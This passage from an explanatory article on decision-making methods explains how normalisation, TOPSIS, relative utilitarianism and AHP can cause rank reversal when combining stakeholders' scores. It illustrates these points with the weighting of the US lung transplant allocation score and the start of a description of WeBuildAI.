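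If the scores are utilities, Karni and Weymark's measure lets the rescaled numbers be read as probabilities. Stakeholder 2 finds *x* exactly as good as a 30% chance of *y* and a 70% chance of *w*. When *z* replaces *w* as the worst option, *x* is as good as a 65% chance of *y* and a 35% chance of *z*. The percentage rises even though stakeholder 2's preferences haven't changed, so a tool that treats it as strength of feeling will wrongly report that stakeholder 2 likes *x* more than before.

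### Which options disturb which divisor

Other divisors are affected by other kinds of added options. The table gives the value of a point from stakeholder 1 relative to a point from stakeholder 2, and the option that leads as a result. The last column adds a different option, *v*, to the original three. Stakeholder 1 scores *v* at 10 and stakeholder 2 scores it at 0, so *x* dominates it. All the figures are calculated from the formulas.

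| Divisor | *x*, *y*, *w* | with *z* | with *z* and a copy of *z* | with *v* instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.69, *x* | 2.69, *x* | 2.69, *x* | 1.65, *y* |
| Vector length | 2.22, *x* | 2.22, *x* | 2.22, *x* | 1.68, *y* |
| Best score | 2.00, *x* | 2.00, *x* | 2.00, *x* | 2.00, *x* |
| Range | 1.00, *y* | 2.00, *x* | 2.00, *x* | 2.00, *x* |
| Standard deviation | 1.02, *y* | 1.69, *y* | 1.88, *x* | 1.76, *x* |
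| Fixed anchors, 0 and 20 | 1.00, *y* | 1.00, *y* | 1.00, *y* | 1.00, *y* |

**Division by the sum** is unaffected by *z*, because zeros add nothing to the sums. Almost any other new option changes the balance of effective weights. A stakeholder who gives the new option a high score gets a larger divisor, and so loses influence over the existing options. Stakeholder 1 likes *v*, so adding *v* hurts stakeholder 1's favourite, *x*. Adding clones has the same effect, as in the street example. The balance stays the same only if the new option's scores are in the same proportion as the existing sums.

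**Vector length** is the square root of the sum of squared scores. It behaves like the sum but responds more to high scores, since squaring magnifies them.

When scores are divided by the **range**, a new option changes a stakeholder's scale only if it is better than their current best or worse than their current worst, so clones have no effect. A dominated option can't set a new best, but it can set a new worst, and then the stakeholder who dislikes it most loses influence. Division by the sum has the opposite effect, so adding *v* weakens stakeholder 1 under the sum but stakeholder 2 under the range. Anyone trying to steer a tool with a decoy therefore needs to know which divisor it uses.

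**Standard deviation** measures how far a stakeholder's scores typically lie from their average. It uses every score, so adding a clone or a middling option can change it. A new option that scores close to the stakeholder's average shrinks the divisor and raises that stakeholder's influence, while one much more than a standard deviation away has the opposite effect. In the table, adding one copy of *z* brings *x* almost level, and adding a second puts it ahead. The second copy has no effect when scores are divided by the range instead.

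**Division by the best score**, which looks safest in the table, is safe when the added option is dominated, because a dominated option never beats its dominator for any stakeholder and so can't raise anyone's best score. An undominated option can raise a best score and change the ranking. For example, if someone adds an option that stakeholder 1 scores at 12 and stakeholder 2 at 0, the ratio falls to 20/12 = 1.67 and *y* overtakes *x*. Ishizaka and Siraj report that Saaty and Vargas published a counterexample of this type in 1984, in which a new option copied an old one on two criteria and set a new maximum on the third.

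Another weakness of the sum, the vector length and the best score is that they depend on where zero lies. If we subtract 10 from each of stakeholder 2's original scores, *x*, *y* and *w* get 3, 10 and 0, and stakeholder 2's preferences, including those between lotteries, stay the same. But dividing by the sum now puts *y* ahead of *x* by 1.14 to 0.86, whereas before it put *x* ahead by 0.93 to 0.84. These divisors make sense only if a score of 0 means the same kind of thing to every stakeholder, an assumption that the range and standard deviation don't need.

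If the scores are multiplied instead of added, the choice of divisors doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing one stakeholder's scores by any number changes every product by the same factor. With the original scores, *x* beats *y* by 130 to 120. Ishizaka and Siraj object that multiplying favours compromise even where nobody wants one. Someone who likes apples and pears equally should prefer a bag of 15 apples and one pear to a bag of five apples and four pears, but the second bag has the higher product, 20 against 15. The ranking also depends on the zero point. Subtracting 10 from one stakeholder's scores makes *y* win by 60 to 30.

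### TOPSIS and its moving targets

A tool can also suffer rank reversal when its effective weights stay put. The best-known case is TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, a fixed formula that Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981. It ranks each option by how near it lies to an imaginary best option and how far from an imaginary worst one. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, note its wide use in practical fields such as supply chains, engineering and health. Its criteria can be stakeholders, and then it works like this:

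1. Divide each stakeholder's scores by their vector length, and multiply by the stakeholder's weight.
2. Build the ideal point from the best value that any option reaches for each stakeholder, and the anti-ideal point from the worst values.
3. Measure each option's straight-line distance to the ideal point, *d*⁺, and to the anti-ideal point, *d*⁻.
4. Rank the options by closeness, *d*⁻/(*d*⁻ + *d*⁺), where higher is better.

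*TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) traces rank reversal in TOPSIS to two causes, the normalisation in step 1 and the reference points in step 2. To isolate the second cause, suppose two equally weighted stakeholders already share a scale from 0 to 10, so step 1 can be skipped. They score option P at 10 and 5, Q at 6 and 10, and R at 0 and 5. The ideal point is (10, 10) and the anti-ideal point is (0, 5). P is 5 from the ideal and 10 from the anti-ideal, so its closeness is 10/15 = 0.667. Q's distances are 4 and 7.81, which give a closeness of 0.661, so P ranks first.

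Adding S, which both stakeholders score at 0, lowers the anti-ideal point to (0, 0). P's distance from it grows only from 10 to 11.18, while Q's grows from 7.81 to 11.66, because Q scores so well with the stakeholder whose worst value fell. Q then leads by 0.745 to 0.691. The scores were not divided by anything, so a changed divisor did not cause this reversal.

TOPSIS therefore needs a repair at both steps, and Costa and colleagues describe a succession of attempts. García-Cascales and Lamata found that dividing by the highest value instead of the vector length helped only partly, so they added fictitious best and worst options to keep the reference points fixed. De Farias Aires and Ferreira later set a range for each criterion in advance and used its ends for both the rescaling and the reference points. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes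 this version as R-TOPSIS. With each range set from 0 to 10, Q beats P by 0.745 to 0.691 whether or not S is on the list.

### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

Rescaling by range and adding with equal weights is called relative utilitarianism, and it has the most developed theory of the methods above. Dhillon and Mertens proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They describe the main weakening as dropping IIA's requirement that collective preferences ignore the intensity of people's preferences.

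*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example that shows a drawback of Arrow's condition in its pairwise form. One person's utilities for *f*, *g* and *h* are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. The condition requires the same collective ranking for every α between 0 and 1, because neither person's order of the options changes. But when α is 0.95, both people value *h* almost as much as their favourite, and when α is 0.05, *h* is nearly worthless to both. Relative utilitarianism gives *h* a total of 2α and each of the other options a total of 1, so *h* comes first when α is above one half and last when it is below.

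Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's condition with independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if every person considers it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. The axiom requires the collective ranking of the other options to stay the same if people's preferences change only about redundant ones. The other requirements include equal treatment of people, a weak condition that the collective ranking respond in the right direction to individual preferences, and continuity, which rules out certain abrupt jumps. Börgers and Choo explain that without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share the same preferences.

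None of this determines which options should define 0 and 1. Dhillon and Mertens take a fixed, encompassing list, whereas most software uses whichever options are available. Peitler and Schlag cover both cases with a looser condition than redundancy. They call an option comparable to a set if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the set, though the lottery may differ from person to person. In effect, a comparable option lies within everyone's existing range.

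Their first theorem keeps Arrow's IIA but weakens menu independence, requiring only that removing a comparable option not change the order of the others. Together with their other axioms, this forces the tool to rescale over the options on offer. In the example, *z* isn't comparable, because no lottery over *x*, *y* and *w* is as bad for stakeholder 2 as *z*. The weakened condition therefore permits the swap, though it violates full menu independence. The second theorem keeps full menu independence and weakens Arrow's IIA in the same way, so that preferences about options off the list are irrelevant only if those options are comparable. The tool must then rescale over every conceivable option. Since *z* is conceivable from the start, *x* leads *y* by 1.65 to 1.6 even before anyone proposes *z*.

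The equal weights come from a symmetry argument. The proof uses one option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. When only these options are available, the people's positions are symmetrical, and Peitler and Schlag show that the planner must be indifferent among these options. That is possible only if every 0-to-1 scale carries the same weight. Adding these options to a real list, or removing them, changes nothing because they are comparable. The theorems require at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options for *n* people, which is eight for two stakeholders. With fewer than 2*n* + 1, other rules satisfy the same axioms.

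The theory doesn't answer the strongest practical objection, which is that rescaling gives people who hardly care as much influence as people who care a lot. If a stakeholder scores every option between 7.0 and 7.1, rescaling stretches those scores to run from 0 to 1, just as it does for someone who uses the whole scale. The stakeholder keeps full influence as the gap shrinks, then loses all of it when the gap reaches zero. Börgers and Choo note a discontinuity of this general kind in relative utilitarianism. The problem is worst when there are few options. With only two, the sum just counts how many stakeholders prefer each one, as it did for Pearce's kindergarten children.

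*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows that a rule can meet Arrow's conditions and still treat everyone alike if people obey the expected-utility axioms and sort all options into just two classes, good and bad, with no differences within a class. The only such rule is approval voting, which counts how many people put each option in the good class. A tool can use this rule if it asks stakeholders only which options are good, but it then cannot record that stakeholder 1 finds *y* acceptable and *x* better.

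### Leaving dominated options off the scale

Arrow called scaling from 0 to 1 over all the options "extremely unsatisfactory". In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) attribute his complaint to the influence of dominated options. To avoid that influence, they propose a scale, which first appeared in 2024, that sets 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best undominated options. An option counts as dominated if a lottery over other options is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The scale gives a theoretical measure of how far an option falls short of the best available one, averaged over people, which they apply to sharing out objects without money.

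Up to a choice of unit, this is the only measure that satisfies six axioms. The first three are respect for unanimity, equal treatment of people, and valuing a lottery at the average value of its possible outcomes. The fourth, a restricted form of independence, requires that removing options not change the gaps between those that remain, provided each person's best outcome and worst undominated outcome are as good as before. The fifth requires that duplicating the whole situation not change those gaps, and the sixth requires that some outcome always count as fully efficient.

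In the example, only *x* and *y* are undominated. Stakeholder 1's scale now runs from 6 to 10 and stakeholder 2's from 13 to 20, so *x* gets 1 + 0 and *y* gets 0 + 1. They tie with or without *w*, *z* or *v*, so the proposal provides the intended stability. However, it discards information about how stakeholder 2 rates *x* against the dominated options, and it always returns a tie when there are two opposed stakeholders and two undominated options.

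The rule fully protects a ranking against dominated decoys, but it is not menu independent, because adding an undominated option can still change the scale. If the new option scores 12 for stakeholder 1 and 5 for stakeholder 2, *x* leads *y* by 1.2 to 1. If it instead scores 0 and 21, *y* leads *x* by 1.475 to 1. The rule also has no scale for a stakeholder who is indifferent among all undominated outcomes, and Gonczarowski and Segev set such cases aside.

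### Fixed anchors

The remaining repair is to set the ends of each scale independently of the options. If both stakeholders' scales run from 0 to 20, *x* gets 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15 and *y* gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Adding or removing other options cannot change these totals. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) makes the same point about TOPSIS, arguing that rescaling removes the risk of rank reversal if suitable minimum and maximum values are chosen for each criterion. Its example ranks students by their grades, which have a fixed minimum and maximum.

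Some partial fixes look similar but fail. Ishizaka and Siraj describe the linking pin method, which sets one chosen option, the link, to 1 on every criterion and scores the others relative to it. The choice of link can then determine which option wins. With *x* as the link, *y* wins by 2.14 to 2, and with *y* as the link, *x* wins by 2.32 to 2. Withdrawing the link can change the order again. Another proposal leaves options added later out of the divisor. This would keep *y* ahead when *z* is added, but a town that started with all four options would get *x*. As Ishizaka and Siraj argue, a method should give the same answer as it would if the analysis were started afresh.

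Fixing the anchors keeps the order stable but doesn't ensure that it is right. Suppose the town fixes stakeholder 1's anchors at 0 and 10. If it fixes stakeholder 2's at 10 and 20, *y* always ranks above *x*, and if it fixes them at 0 and 20, *x* always ranks above *y*. These are the same scales the town used before and after *z* was added. Whoever sets the anchors also sets the stakeholders' effective weights, and menu independence doesn't determine which anchors to choose. Peitler and Schlag similarly warn that if a rule lets a planner pick any reference set of outcomes, the planner could justify almost any decision by picking a convenient set.

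Stakeholders can't safely set their own anchors either, because a narrower range gives them more influence. Stakeholder 2 doubles the value of each of their points by declaring that nothing below 10 is conceivable. Anchors are easier to defend when they come from the setting. Peitler and Schlag give an invented example about a monopolist that may charge students and adults different prices. They scale each group's benefit from 0, where the group gains nothing, to 1, where the price equals the cost of production. Separate prices give each group 0.25. A single price raises adults to about 0.33 and lowers students to about 0.06. If the groups are the same size, separate prices rank higher on this scale, although a single price gives the larger total benefit in money. Choosing between this scale and money is still a moral decision, but neither end of the 0-to-1 scale depends on which policies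 the government is considering.

Anchors can also be set too far apart. Costa and colleagues imagine a grading scale from 0 to 100 on which actual marks run from 15 to 40, and 35 already counts as very good. In a weighted sum, a stakeholder whose scores span only that range moves the totals a quarter as much as one who uses the whole scale. Distant anchors do harm only when they shrink some stakeholders' scores more than others'.

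An option may eventually fall outside the anchors. Costa and colleagues call it an awkward question whether to discard the option or move the anchors and risk rank reversal again. With a weighted sum, one can also let the score exceed 1 or cap it at 1. Suppose both stakeholders' anchors are 0 and 20, and a new option, *u*, gets 5 from stakeholder 1 and 40 from stakeholder 2.

| Response | *x* | *y* | *u* |
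|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse *u* | 1.15 | 1.30 | – |
| Let the score run past 1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| Cap the score at 1 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Move stakeholder 2's top anchor to 40 | 0.825 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Moving one stakeholder's anchor reverses the order of *x* and *y*, for the same reason that *z* did. Moving both top anchors to 40 would halve every total in the second row and keep the same order. A tool that must extend its scale should therefore extend every stakeholder's scale by the same factor and rescore earlier options on the new scales.

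Capping protects the old order but discards information about the newcomer. An option with scores of 6 and 40 would tie with *y*, even though stakeholder 2 likes it far more and stakeholder 1 doesn't mind. Costa and colleagues deliberately include a cap in their version of TOPSIS. The decision maker sets a desired level, above which extra performance adds nothing to the score, and a minimum level, below which the method excludes an option before any rescaling. They demonstrate the method on three toy examples. A cap suits a criterion such as a safety margin, where performance beyond a certain level has no further value. It is less suitable for a stakeholder's interests, because it ignores any preference stronger than the designer expected.

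Allowing scores outside the anchors keeps the order of *x* and *y* and respects unanimity, but it rewards exaggeration, since stakeholder 2 can make *u* win by writing 40. A tool that allows such scores should ask for the reasons behind each one, and someone other than the stakeholder who benefits should decide whether to accept it.

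## Drawing weights from stakeholders: pairwise comparison and the US lung score

Fixed anchors define scores of 0 and 1, but someone still has to supply the stated weights. In AHP, the weights are derived from people's comparisons of two things at a time. The US formula for ranking candidates for donor lungs began with such an exercise, in which patients, doctors and others compared attributes that might give a candidate priority.

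### From one person's judgements to weights

Suppose a respondent compares three attributes of people waiting for a lung transplant: medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, and closeness to the donor's hospital. She judges urgency twice as important as survival, survival four times as important as closeness, and urgency four times as important as closeness. AHP arranges these answers in a comparison matrix. Each entry is the ratio of the row attribute's importance to the column attribute's, so entries mirrored across the diagonal are reciprocals.

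| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness | Row product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Closeness | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last three columns show the geometric mean method. It multiplies the entries in each row, takes the *n*th root for *n* items, and divides each root by the sum of the roots so that the weights add up to 1.

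Saaty's own method takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. The calculation starts with equal weights. For each row, it multiplies each entry by the current weight of that column's attribute and adds the results to get the row's new weight. It then rescales the new weights to add up to 1, and repeats these steps until the weights stop changing. The final weights *w* satisfy *Aw* = λ*w*, where *A* is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. This is still the most popular procedure, according to *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026). It gives the same weights as the geometric mean for three items, but the two can differ for four or more if the judgements are inconsistent.

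The judgements above are slightly inconsistent. Two of them together imply that urgency is eight times (two times four) as important as closeness, but the respondent judged it only four times as important. For perfectly consistent answers, λ equals *n*. Here λ is 3.054, so the inconsistency index, (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), is 0.027. Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled matrices of the same size gives a consistency ratio of about 0.05. By Saaty's rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

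Even with an acceptable consistency ratio, the eigenvector method can rank items differently depending on how the question is worded. A questionnaire can ask how many times more important one item is than another, or how many times less important, and matching answers to the two versions contain the same information. In a five-item example that Bozóki and Csató reproduce, with a consistency ratio of 0.082, the second item beats the first by 39.0 to 36.6 under one wording and loses by 36.4 to 40.6 under the other. The geometric mean avoids this because switching the wording turns every row product into its reciprocal, which exactly reverses the order of the scores and so leaves the ranking by importance unchanged.

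### Merging many people's answers

A tool can merge people's judgements into one matrix and derive weights from it, or derive each person's weights and merge those. The first method is known in the AHP literature as aggregation of individual judgements, and the second as aggregation of individual priorities.

Merging several people's judgements requires a geometric mean. If one person considers urgency four times as important as survival and another considers it a quarter as important, the two answers should cancel out. Their ordinary average is 2.125 whether urgency is compared with survival or survival with urgency, so each attribute would come out more than twice as important as the other. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) gives the version for people with unequal influence, which raises each person's judgement to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the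 results.

If the tool uses geometric means throughout, both routes lead to the same weights, as *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes, because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. With the eigenvector method, they can lead to different winners. Bozóki and Csató give an example with two people's matrices for five options. Each person's own weights put option 1 ahead of option 2, by 23.06 to 22.43. Merging the judgements first puts option 2 ahead, by 23.12 to 22.69, so the group's ranking of the two options is the reverse of both members' rankings. The geometric mean ties options 1 and 2 for each person and for the group, so the example depends on a narrow margin, but the eigenvector method still breaks the requirement to respect unanimity.

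The routes can also give different results when a tool takes the ordinary average of finished weights, even if everyone's comparisons are perfectly consistent. For example, Cleo weights urgency, survival and closeness in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, and Dan weights them 1 : 4 : 4.

| | Urgency | Survival | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Dan | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Ordinary average of weights | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
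| Merged judgements | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.275 |

Urgency leads under the ordinary average, and survival leads when the tool merges the judgements. The ordinary average also allows rank reversal. If the organisers drop closeness from the questionnaire, Cleo's weights for urgency and survival become 0.75 and 0.25, and Dan's become 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are then 0.475 and 0.525, so survival overtakes urgency although neither person has changed their mind about how the two compare. When the tool merges the judgements, urgency has 0.87 times the weight of survival with or without closeness.

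*Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023) argues on similar grounds that weights should be merged by geometric mean rather than the ordinary average, because they are shares of a whole. The drawback is that one very low weight has a large effect. With two people, dividing one person's weight for an attribute by 100 divides the merged weight by 10 before rescaling.

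*ThinkDecision* (2026) presents an open-source web tool that applies fixed AHP formulas and supports both routes. It recommends merging judgements when a panel acts as a single body and merging weights when members represent different interests, as stakeholders usually do. In its case study of choosing a business software supplier, the two routes began to diverge when the average difference between people's weights passed about 0.20. Cleo and Dan differ by 0.37. One case can't establish a general threshold, but the average difference is easy to calculate and can help identify when the choice of route may decide the result.

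### Comparing options or rating them

AHP can score the options in two ways. In its relative mode, people compare the options with one another under each criterion, just as they compare the criteria. In its ratings mode, they set a scale for each criterion beforehand and rate each option on it, as Saaty's gourmet does with restaurants.

Relative mode can produce rank reversal through the divisor, as in the street example, and through inconsistent judgements, even with a single criterion. Suppose someone judges option *x* to be 1.2 times as good as *y*, so *x* ranks first. When *z* is added, the same person judges *x* to be twice as good as *z*, and *y* three times as good as *z*. The row products are 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for *x* and 3/1.2 = 2.5 for *y*, so *y* now ranks first. This happens even though the person's direct comparison of *x* and *y* hasn't changed and the consistency ratio is only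 about 0.04. A defender of AHP could fairly reply that the comparisons with *z* are indirect evidence about *x* and *y*, because they imply that *y* is 1.5 times as good as *x*. If so, the tool should show the person the contradiction and let them choose which judgement to trust.

Ratings mode uses fixed anchors, so an option's total depends only on its own ratings and the weights. Adding or removing another option therefore can't change the order of the rest unless someone also revises the scales or the weights. AHP's ideal mode, which divides by the best score, doesn't guarantee this, because a new best option changes the divisor.

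### Uniformly stronger judgements

The order can also change when the list of options stays the same. In the NASA exercise on habitat capabilities, astronauts said only which of two capabilities mattered more, or that they tied, and the analysts gave each preference a strength of 2. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the weights for the first six capabilities from the same answers, using a strength of 6. Under the eigenvector method, trash removal had been third, just ahead of a room table by 0.163 to 0.162, but the recalculation put the table ahead by 0.147 to 0.137.

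The 2025 paper presented this as a new type of rank reversal. *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026) credits earlier work, including a 1993 study by Genest and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Petróczy and Csató that formalised the requirement. Calvo and Mazurek also measured how often the order changes in simulations. For each matrix size, they generated 5,000 sets of random preferences, in which each pair was equally likely to be a tie or a preference either way, and raised the common strength from 2 to each whole number up to 9.

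| Items compared | Order changes | Order changes, consistency ratio below 0.1 | Winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 52.3% | 10.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 94.2% | 15.5% |

These figures are for the eigenvector method. They show that passing the consistency check does not rule out a change, but they don't measure how often real stakeholders would see one, because the simulated respondents answered at random. About 60 to 70% of these respondents passed the check, so it is a weak filter when every preference has a strength of only 2. The percentages in the second and third columns also count broken ties as changes.

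The geometric mean avoids this problem because raising every judgement to the power *k* raises every row's score to the power *k*, which leaves the order unchanged. However, this applies only to the order of the items that people compared. If those items are attributes, their weights still change, which can reverse the ranking of the options. Suppose candidate P scores 100 on urgency and 20 on survival, Q scores 60 and 80, and both score 0 on closeness. With the weights from the first table, P leads by 61.6 to 60.4. If the respondent had expressed the same preferences more mildly, so that each judgement was the square root of the original, the weights would be 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and Q would lead by 55.2 to 51.7. Anyone who turns "more important" into a number should therefore test whether a different number would change the final ranking.

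### How the lung score got its weights

The US lung composite allocation score has ranked transplant candidates nationally since March 9, 2023. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that in 2024, 3,710 people joined the waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors. The score is a fixed formula. Statistical models estimate how long each candidate would live with and without a transplant, but no model is trained to choose among candidates. The candidates are the options it ranks, and the stakeholders are the people whose views helped set the weights.

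The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US organ allocation policy, previously sorted lung candidates into 36 ordered classes by distance, age and blood type. A very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor ranked below a much less urgent one at 249. To find out what weights this policy implied, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a points formula to 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018, which averaged 402 candidates each. The formula's rankings agreed fairly closely with the actual ones; the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.80.

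Stewart and colleagues measured each attribute's importance by the gap in points between its best and worst values. Distance accounted for about 81% of the total, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. James Alcorn of UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, recalled in an interview it published, *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, that the weight on distance had shocked many people.

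The 81% depends heavily on the range of distances in the data, which ran to 4,415 nautical miles. If the farthest candidate had been 1,000 miles away, the same formula would have given distance 48%. Distance would still come first, but a figure that changes this much with the range is a poor match for the weights people give when asked how important distance is.

OPTN put that question to the public in an AHP exercise between August 4 and October 1, 2020. The exercise covered six attributes: medical urgency, survival after transplant, candidate biology, being a child, having been a living donor, and placement efficiency, which covers the cost and difficulty of moving organs over a distance. According to the meeting summary from OPTN (2020), 44% of the nearly 200 respondents were transplant hospital professionals, 31% were patients, and 9% were staff of the organisations that recover organs.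 The patient category had 57 members, including relatives and donors, and only 17% of them, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., where a committee member had encouraged them to take part.

Most groups ranked children and survival after transplant near the top, and prior donors and placement efficiency at the bottom. Organ recovery staff ranked prior donors first, gave more weight to placement efficiency, and put candidate biology last. All groups combined gave placement efficiency 10% of the weight, and OPTN's lung committee, which did the exercise separately, gave it 9%. They differed more on survival after transplant. The committee gave urgency about three times as much weight as survival, but several groups of respondents weighted the two about equally. Some of that gap may reflect different readings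 of the question, since one meeting attendee suggested that respondents were thinking of long-term survival rather than the one year the measure then covered. OPTN later extended the measure to five years.

The exercise informed the final weights but didn't determine them. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated six sets of weights on candidates from 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, 435 simulated candidates died waiting. With urgency and survival weighted equally, the number fell to 260, 269 or 280, depending on whether placement efficiency got 10%, 15% or 20%. Weighting urgency twice as heavily as survival reduced it further, to between 231 and 247. The committee still chose equal weights. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for OPTN's board, that weights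 of 25% each gave the best combined survival before and after transplant and matched the public's answers.

A team from MIT and UNOS chose target outcomes first and then searched for weights to meet them, using machine learning to avoid running a slow simulation for every set of weights. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, found that the trade-off between travel distance and deaths on the waiting list shifted at a placement efficiency weight of about 10%. Lowering the weight further made organs travel farther without saving many more lives, while raising it above 10% increased waiting-list deaths considerably. They also sampled 10,000 random sets of weights to see how extra points for hard-to-match patients affected each blood group, which helped the committee settle on a weight of 5% for blood type.

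### Whether a candidate's score depends on who else is waiting

The table lists what earns points and how many are available. The last column shows the weights in effect since May 2026, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Attribute | What determines the points | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
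| Survival after transplant | Expected days alive in the following five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Share of donors with a compatible blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Share of donors the candidate's immune system would reject | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Share of donors of an incompatible height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Child | Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Prior living donor | Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
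| Placement efficiency | Distance from donor hospital to transplant hospital | 10 | 15 |

None of these depends on the other candidates. Urgency points, for example, are 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24, where *d* is the expected number of days alive. Someone expected to live the whole year gets 0, someone expected to die at once gets 23.61, and someone expected to live half the year gets 3.9. The scale runs from 0 to 365 days regardless of who is on the list. Blood type, antibodies and height matter in relation to donors, not other candidates, and the policy converts them into points through fixed tables and formulas.

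The formula makes the score menu independent, meaning that for a given donor, adding or removing a candidate can't change the order of two others. Ties go to whoever has waited longer, which also depends only on the two candidates. Their order can differ between donors because their distances from the donor differ. It can also change when OPTN updates the survival models or donor tables, or when its review board grants a candidate extra points because the formula scored them too low. Knowledge of other candidates could influence a score only through the review board, whose members exercise judgement.

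### Outcomes and the 2026 change

Early results agree with the simulations. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list since 2023, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access appears to have improved for women and short candidates, but patients with blood type O and those with many antibodies remain at a disadvantage. Respiratory Therapy describes a study led by Mary Raddawi in which the sickest candidates benefited most. These results come from comparing periods before and after the change, so other developments could account for part of the improvement.

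The review also notes longer travel distances and more organs going to patients out of score order, and a stable ranking doesn't help a candidate who is passed over. In November 2025 OPTN's board responded with an emergency measure that raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, cut the other weights proportionally, and introduced a new distance scale. It took effect in May 2026 and lapses after a year unless the board renews or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation, in *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, objects that the lung committee unanimously opposed the measure. Public commenters on OPTN's page about the change add that early modeling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients, which would fit the trade-off Papalexopoulos and colleagues found.

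Under the published formulas, two candidates at the same distance from the donor keep their order, because all their other points shrink by the same factor, 17/18. Candidates at different distances can swap places, because being 40 miles away instead of 500 used to be worth 1.7 points and is now worth 3.5. A candidate 500 miles away who led one 40 miles away by 3 points on everything else used to rank higher but now ranks lower. This isn't rank reversal in the strict sense, since the board deliberately changed how much distance counts.

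### Adding an attribute or a group to the exercise

Suppose OPTN decided to give points for time spent waiting. If it cut the other weights by the same proportion, as it did in 2026, any two candidates who had waited equally long would keep their order. If it instead reran the AHP with a seventh attribute and took the ordinary average of people's weights, the balance between the original six could shift, as it did for Cleo and Dan. A candidate who was strong on urgency could then overtake one who was strong on survival, even though both had waited equally long and no respondent had changed their mind about urgency or survival. Combining respondents' judgements by geometric mean prevents this if each respondent's judgements are consistent.

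The weights also depend on how the questionnaire divides attributes. The 2020 exercise treated candidate biology as one of six items, so a respondent who considers every item equally important would give it one sixth of the weight. If the questionnaire had listed blood type, antibodies and height separately, biology would have received three eighths from a respondent with the same view.

If every respondent counts equally, an added group influences the weights in proportion to its size. If 50 more organ recovery staff had joined the 196 respondents in the final count and given placement efficiency an average of 30%, the overall average would have risen from 10% to 14%. Giving each group a fixed share of the influence would prevent a recruitment drive from having this effect, but someone would have to choose the shares. In either case, the candidates' scores would stay the same until the board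 adopted new weights, which it did in 2025 without asking the public first.

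## Combining stakeholders' rankings by vote

OPTN asked people for their views once and then fixed a formula. A tool can instead keep a model of each stakeholder's preferences and have the models vote on every decision, which researchers call virtual democracy. One example is WeBuildAI, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin designed with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When grocers and other donors call with surplus food, a dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there.

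### How WeBuildAI ranks recipients

In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, reported that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient. Sending food where the need is greatest can mean longer drives, so the researchers asked the people affected how to balance the two. They recruited 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. (One of the six volunteers was really a couple who took part together.)

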